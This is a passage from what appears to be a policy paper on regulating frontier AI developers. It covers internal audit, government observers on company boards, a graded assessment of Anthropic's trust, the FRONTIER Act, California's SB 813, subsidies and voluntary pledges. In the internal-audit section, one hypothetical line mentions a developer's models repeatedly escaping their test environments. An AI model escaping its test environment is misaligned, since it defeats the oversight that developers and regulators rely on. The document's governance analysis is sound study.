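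### Internal audit and the independent-agency model

A safety committee of part-time directors depends on employees to tell it what is wrong, and those employees usually work for the chief executive. In a 2024 Lawfare article, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo traced this problem through OpenAI's rules at the time. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. Its members rotated every year and had no protection from removal. If the staff who tested models found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it got its information from people the chief executive had chosen.

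Caputo's remedy comes from US government agencies that the president does not directly control. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on its securities instead of money from Congress. Caputo would give a lab's safety teams similar protection. The board would ratify appointments to the teams, the chief executive couldn't dismiss members at will, and the company would set aside money for their work, which wouldn't depend on the company's growth for funding.

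A regulator can check all three protections through board resolutions, employment contracts and bank records. The protections also give the regulator events to watch for, such as a safety chief leaving shortly before a major release. The separate fund may secure a safety researcher's salary, but it protects less than it seems to because a researcher with a large shareholding still loses money when a launch is delayed.

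Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could have gone into useful products. American courts have become less willing to let agencies operate outside the president's control, for much the same reasons. Caputo replies that the executive branch serves the public, whereas an AI lab's profit motive can diverge from the public good, so the lab needs the internal check more. Caputo still concludes that outside regulation would be necessary, so the article supports adding these protections to regulation, not replacing regulation with them.

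In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (*Risk Analysis*, 2024), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applies an ordinary corporate framework that divides responsibility for risk into three lines. At an AI lab, the first line would be the researchers who build a model, who would manage its risks from day to day. The second would be specialists in risk and compliance, who would support and challenge the researchers. The third would be internal auditors, who would check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board instead of to senior managers.

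The auditors would ask, for example, whether the company ran the safety tests it promised, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether the board received an accurate account. They wouldn't decide whether to release a model. Schuett argues that internal audit could expose ineffective practices, give directors a truer picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. He also acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot a bad practice.

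This condition is unusually easy for a large company to meet. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and although Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, does not, large companies usually have one anyway. But a careless developer could also meet the condition by asking its financial auditors to add a page on AI. The regulator should therefore check whether the auditors include people who understand model testing and, above all, review their past findings. A list of serious findings with the dates on which managers fixed them is strong evidence that the function works. If the auditors filed clean reports for three years while the company's models kept escaping their test environments, the function probably isn't working.

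### Government-appointed directors and observers

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let the government fill seats on a company's board. A regulator can easily confirm that these seats exist, and the company can't quietly abolish them. A careless company would also dislike them more than a careful one, since it has more to hide.

A director can vote but owes legal duties to the company and may not be free to pass on what the board discusses. The company can instead agree in advance that a non-voting observer will report to the regulator. Since one vote in seven rarely decides anything, the observer's information is probably more useful than a director's vote. OpenAI has a private version of this arrangement. According to Stokel-Walker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and sits in on the company's board meetings as a non-voting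 observer.

Managers can get round either role by settling matters informally and bringing the board a finished decision. The government may also leave the seats empty. Presidents could once appoint five of the 18 directors at each of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but George W. Bush stopped filling those seats in 2004. The government had to take control of both companies in 2008. Filling the seats might well have changed nothing, since public directors would still have been a minority.

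A deeper problem with relying on government appointees is that the government has its own interests. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, a director appointed by the same administration might have pressed the company to accept them. Long fixed terms, appointment by a technical agency, or the use of observers who can report but not vote would reduce this risk.

### What outside auditors can check

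Illinois's yearly audits will cover some of these features, because auditors must look at how a developer "designates and empowers" the senior staff responsible for its internal controls. That wording fits a safety chief or an internal audit team well, but it doesn't obviously extend to the trustees or shareholders who choose the board. A regulator that wanted to reward those arrangements would therefore have to check them itself.

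Outside Illinois, auditors have less evidence to work with. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies needn't publish much. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Finding independent people for that work may be difficult. Cuéllar, the trustee who went to Anthropic, co-wrote the report, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

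An auditor with access can establish that a committee exists, who appointed it, what it received and when, and whether managers acted on its advice. Whether its members would stand up to a chief executive when billions of dollars are at stake cannot be established in advance. The best substitute is evidence that the committee has won smaller disagreements.

### Grading Anthropic's trust

The LTBT is a good test case because Anthropic published a lot about it when it listed its shares. The grades are based on public filings and reporting about them. An A means a regulator could rely on the feature without further evidence, and an F means the regulator should give the feature no weight.

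| Criterion | Grade | Main reason | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | B | The trust agreement is now public | Publish every agreement that limits how the trust votes |
| Hard to change | C | Founders and employees together can override the trust | Require an outsider's consent and 90 days' notice |
| Bears on releases | C | The trust elects directors but has no say over releases | Say in the charter who approves risky releases |
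| Costs careless companies more | B | Founders can't form a board majority alone | Let the trust fill its fourth seat without consent |
| Use leaves a trace | D | Little evidence of what trustees have advised or changed | Publish a yearly log of advice and responses |

The grade for observability would have been much lower before Anthropic published the trust agreement. In early October, loops noticed that the charter refers to an unpublished voting agreement that might bind the trust. The S-1's exhibits include a stockholders' agreement, but some commercial terms remain hidden. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, so outsiders can't tell how much money a delayed release would put at risk. Anthropic could show those figures to a regulator in confidence.

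Stokel-Walker describes the trust's structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree, but the override that Mowshowitz describes needs only the founders and employees, none of whom are independent of the company. The trust was originally designed to become harder to override. Its lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the required supermajority of stockholders would grow over time, because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. A secret change is at least unlikely now, since a listed company must usually report a charter amendment within four business days.

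The trust influences releases indirectly. According to KSL, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, according to loops. The charter in force before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. However, the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Adding a sentence to the charter that gives the safety and risk committee the power to delay a release above a stated level of risk would improve this grade more than any change to the trust.

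Evidence of use gets the lowest grade. One of the trust's board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on October 7, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The trustees' commentary takes up about two pages at the end of Anthropic's public benefit report. A defender could fairly answer that Anthropic designed the trust for "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company, so it should be quiet most of the time. A log of what the trustees advised at those junctures, and what management then did, would show whether they were quiet because they agreed with management. Anthropic could give the regulator the full log and publish a version without commercial details.

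The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. Frazier calls it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the company has said that trustees consult it when they choose new ones. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four sitting trustees has made a career in it. Anthropic would lose almost nothing if the trustees added someone who had, without consulting management.

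OpenAI's safety committee would score higher than the trust on durability and on its effect on releases, but it would not score higher on evidence of use until OpenAI publishes the committee's requests.

### Which features could support relief

Two features could support some relief: a safety committee with the power to stop a release, and a safety chief and internal auditors who report to the board. A rule should prevent the company from weakening either one without an outsider's consent. The relief should be modest and shouldn't remove the inspections that show whether the features work. A regulator might accept the internal auditors' reports in place of some routine filings but keep the yearly outside audit. A government observer could justify similar relief, because a regulator with an observer present needs fewer written summaries.

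Companies should publicly disclose whether a nonprofit or trust elects their directors, along with trustees' finances, executives' pay and whistleblower protections. These facts help a regulator decide where to look and what to ask. None of them justifies less frequent scrutiny, though a trust that elected a clear majority of directors, published its agreements and had visibly used its power would come close. A PBC purpose clause should not count toward lighter regulation.

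The second premise is therefore true of many features, but those a lawyer can verify from the charter alone are mostly the least important. Checking a committee's records takes more work than reading a charter, but an auditor can do it, and auditors are much easier to hire than AI researchers.

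## Mandates, certification and subsidies as alternatives

If an auditor can check whether a safety committee works, a legislature could require every large developer to have one instead of rewarding the few that do. It could also reward audited practices at any company, or subsidize good structures and leave the safety rules unchanged. To be justified, lighter regulation for safety-oriented structures has to do better than these options, each of which avoids at least one of its problems.

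### Requiring good governance of every large developer

Under a mandate, the regulator doesn't have to sort careful companies from careless ones, and no company gets less oversight. Adopting a safeguard also doesn't put a cautious developer at a disadvantage, since its rivals must adopt it too. American law already mandates some governance features. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, almost every company listed on a US exchange has needed an audit committee of independent directors, and none gets lighter accounting rules in return.

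A law of this kind must define which companies it covers, and most AI laws do so at least partly by the computing power used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasoned before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

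The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or use a regulated model to find a more efficient design for the next one. Legislators would have to decide how much of that work counts, and companies would have a reason to arrange it to stay below the regulatory threshold.

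Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large AI developers as companies. This is called entity-based regulation and is common in finance and insurance. A company's yearly spending on AI research could determine whether the rules apply to it. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects its algorithms from theft and watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be.

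Unlike governance-contingent regulation, entity-based regulation sets a company's duties by its size. But it would remove the obstacle that stopped the FDA's precertification pilot, which was that the statute required the agency to judge devices rather than developers. Its main weakness is that a spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for particular models still have a role.

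### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, combines thresholds for computing power and company size. It sets duties at three levels, and each level adds to the one before. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

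| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A safety framework, a yearly outside audit, quarterly summaries on internal use, a statement of ownership |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

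An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body with a government licence to assess whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether that framework was good enough. The IVO would also judge the company's "governance policies and practices", its monitoring and its response to the risks it finds.

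The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so managers could not soften it before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments after a serious incident. It would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had approved inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it.

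The bill offers no relief to developers with good governance. The Commerce Department could raise the size and computing thresholds, but it couldn't exempt a company because of who elects its directors. Only the IVO gets protection from lawsuits. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Good governance might still earn a developer somewhat lighter treatment, based on what an assessor had found inside the company. Each IVO would decide how often to report based on the risks it saw, but it would have to report on every developer at least twice a year. It might therefore visit a well-run developer every six months and a badly run one every two months.

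The FRONTIER Act is weaker than it looks as a mandate for good governance. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the government, but it lists no penalty for declining to follow a recommendation about governance. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, so the pressure would come mainly from public embarrassment. The size test also has a gap, because a lab that spent $12 billion on research but had sold less than $50 million worth of products would have only the duties of the smallest developers.

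LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027. If it did pass, it would largely displace state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, leaving states few duties from which to offer relief.

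### What mandates do badly

A company can comply with a mandate on paper, just as it can with a condition for relief. Federal rules required Silicon Valley Bank's parent company to have a chief risk officer, but the post was vacant for about eight months in 2022, the year before the bank failed.

Legislators could also require the wrong structure, and every developer would then have to adopt it. This risk is small for a safety committee or an internal audit team, which any company can add without changing its owners. It is much larger for rules on who elects the directors. A law requiring a nonprofit or a trust to choose most of the board would force Google and Meta to take power away from their founders and shareholders, although there is little evidence that this would make them safer.

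Lighter regulation is therefore easiest to justify as a reward for features that are too disruptive to impose on everyone. Nonprofit control and trustee elections are such features, but they are also among the hardest for a regulator to connect with safer releases. The features that could support relief, such as a safety committee with power to halt a release, are easy enough to adopt that a regulator could require them of every large developer.

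The strongest mandate would be a federal charter, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention as another way to reach their goal. American companies normally choose which state to incorporate in, and they can change both the state and much of their structure by a vote. A federally chartered company would need federal permission to make such a change.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which Congress did not pass, shows what a charter might contain. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter, consider the interests of everyone their conduct affects and let employees elect at least 40 percent of their directors. The main objection to using such charters for AI is that revoking one, the government's ultimate sanction, would shut down the company.

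Registering models would give the government a sanction that is easier to use. Under the scheme in Hadfield (2026), *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a developer would confidentially tell the government how large its most advanced models are, what data it trained them on, how it tested them and what risks it knows about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Officials could quickly stop the use of one model by suspending its registration, while leaving the company in business.

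Hadfield first proposed this in 2023 with the publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later served as an Anthropic trustee. Officials know little about frontier models beyond what developers choose to disclose, so they have little basis for deciding which developers deserve lighter rules. The scheme addresses that lack of information without requiring any particular tests or governance.

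### Certification and protection from lawsuits

Certification rewards a company for practices that an outsider has checked. The best-known proposal is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

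Supporters of certification argue that private bodies could hire experts and update their standards faster than a government agency. They also think liability law is too unpredictable for AI, because a developer could take reasonable care and still face an enormous judgment. They say certification would give developers a clear standard to meet.

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this plan. Its original text would have protected certified developers from all tort claims (civil claims for harm), according to policy researcher Anton Leicht's article in The Dispatch, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. Leicht compares the private certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that gave risky loans good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

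Leicht also points out that the scheme works only if ordinary liability remains a serious threat to developers. Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment, an expected cost of $100 million, and certification costs $60 million. The developer will apply for certification. If legislators then reform liability law so that careful developers face only a 1 percent chance, the expected cost falls to $50 million and certification is no longer worth the price. Legislators who relied on certification would therefore have a reason to leave bad liability law in place. They might also neglect the government's own expertise, although only the government can stop a dangerous release.

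Leicht also objects that developers who expect AI to transform the world won't care much about a lawsuit years later. If so, liability does little to restrain them, but protection from it would also give them little reason to seek certification.

Certification rests on better evidence than corporate structure does, because an assessor looks at what the company does. The weak part of Ball's plan is the reward, which is protection from liability. Admati and colleagues showed in their model that generous discounts on liability can make misconduct more profitable even when a compliance programme works. The public also can't recover what it lost while the protection was in force.

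SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. A California State Assembly analysis describes a later version with a state commission that would set minimum standards, as well as "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond what the law required. The legislature passed the final version on August 30, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, as the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

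The final law, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission, the advanced standards and the liability shield. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how to designate IVOs and when to suspend them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If they do, they may pay it market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on its findings.

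A developer that does hire an auditor gets a small and uncertain benefit. If someone sues over harm from its AI system, the fact that an audit followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer keeps all its duties and can cite the audit as evidence of care, but the plaintiff can still argue that the developer was careless. Judges may, however, give the audit more weight than legislators intended. Edelman and colleagues found that courts hearing discrimination cases came to treat the mere existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fairness.

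The European Union reduces the administrative burden on AI developers that commit to certain practices. The European Commission told developers that signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than demonstrating compliance in their own way. It would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and it could count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. Companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information.

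The underlying law applies equally to companies that sign and companies that don't, so the Commission gives up little. Signing also doesn't depend on corporate structure. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but so did Google, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused. The scheme's weakness is that a company gets easier treatment when it signs, before anyone has checked whether it keeps its commitments. US customs officials took a similar risk when they gave new members of their trusted-trader scheme benefits before visiting them.

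### Paying with money instead of lighter rules

Under the subsidy argument, the public should compensate companies for adopting a safety-oriented structure. A government could do that with money, through a tax credit or a preference in government contracts, and leave every inspection, audit and filing in place. Legislators can also see what a tax credit costs, but nobody can accurately measure the risk that lighter oversight creates for the public.

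If Anthropic's structure delayed releases enough to waste even 1 percent of the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due within a year, a subsidy would have to be about $700 million a year to offset the loss. Legislators might reasonably refuse to pay this to one of the most valuable companies in the world. But if the disadvantage is that large, regulatory relief would have to be just as large to offset it, and the public would bear that burden in another form.

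An ordinary tax credit might not help the companies that need it most. The federal research credit, for example, only reduces the tax a company owes, so a lab that is losing money has to save it for later years. Congress dealt with this problem for clean energy in 2022 by letting companies sell certain credits for cash, and it could do the same for AI companies.

A preference in government contracts costs less, and its size can be set precisely. When a federal agency compares bids, it treats a bid up to 10 percent above a large competitor's as the lower one if it comes from a small firm in a designated poor area, so a $108 million bid can beat a $100 million one. An agency buying AI services could give the same advantage to developers with a working safety committee.

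The government still has to check that companies qualify for such preferences. In 2008, GAO investigators used false documents to get four fictitious companies into the programme for poor areas. Contracts also give the government influence that it may use for other purposes, and Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract shows that a buyer can punish the restraint a preference was meant to encourage. A lab also won't change its structure to get a preference if government work is a small part of its revenue.

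### Voluntary pledges and the rules that labs ask for

Pledges are the quickest alternative because they don't require a new law. A White House pledge in September 2026 covered internal controls and audits, which are among the easier parts of governance for outsiders to verify. Companies usually face no penalty for breaking a pledge, although the Federal Trade Commission can pursue those whose public promises deceive consumers.

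An earlier set of White House pledges had mixed results. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, and some may have kept their security measures secret for good reason. A government that relied on these pledges would have had the same difficulty distinguishing companies that kept their measures secret from companies that had not kept their commitments.

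Labs with safety-oriented structures have a mixed record of welcoming strict rules, though supporters of relief might expect them to do so. Welcoming such rules would be some evidence that a lab can be trusted with lighter ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when its nonprofit controlled the company. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

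In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law now in force, which set it apart from companies that opposed state regulation altogether. But Anthropic already had the safety framework that the law requires, so supporting it took little sacrifice. A lab shows that it wants strict rules when it proposes duties that would burden the lab itself, such as letting an outsider delay its releases. The same test applies to Anthropic's own draft bill, which caused a dispute when it leaked. A draft that mostly turns a lab's current practices into law may still be good policy, but it is weak evidence of how the lab would behave under lighter supervision.

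### When relief for structure would be most defensible

A legislature might still want to regulate companies more lightly if they adopt a safety-oriented structure, perhaps because it can't pass a mandate or doesn't want to pay a subsidy. Five conditions would make this much safer, and each has a precedent in older schemes.

Every developer should keep a minimum set of duties, however good its corporate structure. Bank regulators set such a minimum when they agreed on the 72.5 percent capital floor for banks that use their own risk models. For AI, the minimum should include incident reporting, a yearly outside audit, a common set of safety tests and government power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, would apply to every frontier developer.

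The relief should cover only requirements that the regulator can reinstate before much harm occurs. The 18-month examination cycle for small, well-rated banks is a precedent, because regulators can end it at any time. Routine filing requirements could be relaxed if the company keeps the underlying records. The relief should not include protection from lawsuits or a shorter review before a company publishes a model's weights.

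A trial period would let the regulator compare its own judgment with the company's before relying on the company, as the FAA did when it and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks. Because AI developers release few models, a trial would need to last at least a year or two. The regulator should be free to end it without proving misconduct.

Developers that receive relief should also have to give notice before they change who controls them, as OpenAI already must for significant changes to its governance. The ownership statements in the FRONTIER Act would not be enough, because they cover only large shareholders. Anthropic's trustees own no equity, so the company could change how they elect directors without changing its list of owners. The notice rule would therefore have to cover voting rights, trust agreements and the powers of the safety committee. Relief should pause while the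 regulator reviews the change, much as bank regulators suspend the longer examination cycle after a change of control.

Finally, a developer should lose relief automatically after a serious incident. The airline that stayed in the American customs scheme through 37 more incidents shows the danger of leaving this to officials' discretion. OSHA's 2013 rule is a better model because it makes a worksite's trusted status inactive soon after a death or catastrophe. The developer could regain its relief if an investigation found that its safeguards had worked as well as anyone could expect.

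Automatic loss of relief gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for concealment has to be much larger than the value of the relief. Suppose losing relief costs a developer $10 million, and a developer caught concealing an incident loses the relief and also pays a fine. With a fine of $10 million, concealment has a lower expected cost than reporting unless the chance of discovery is at least 50 percent. With a fine of $40 million, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Protected whistleblowers and outside auditors would raise the chance of discovery, which is another reason to keep both for every developer that receives relief.
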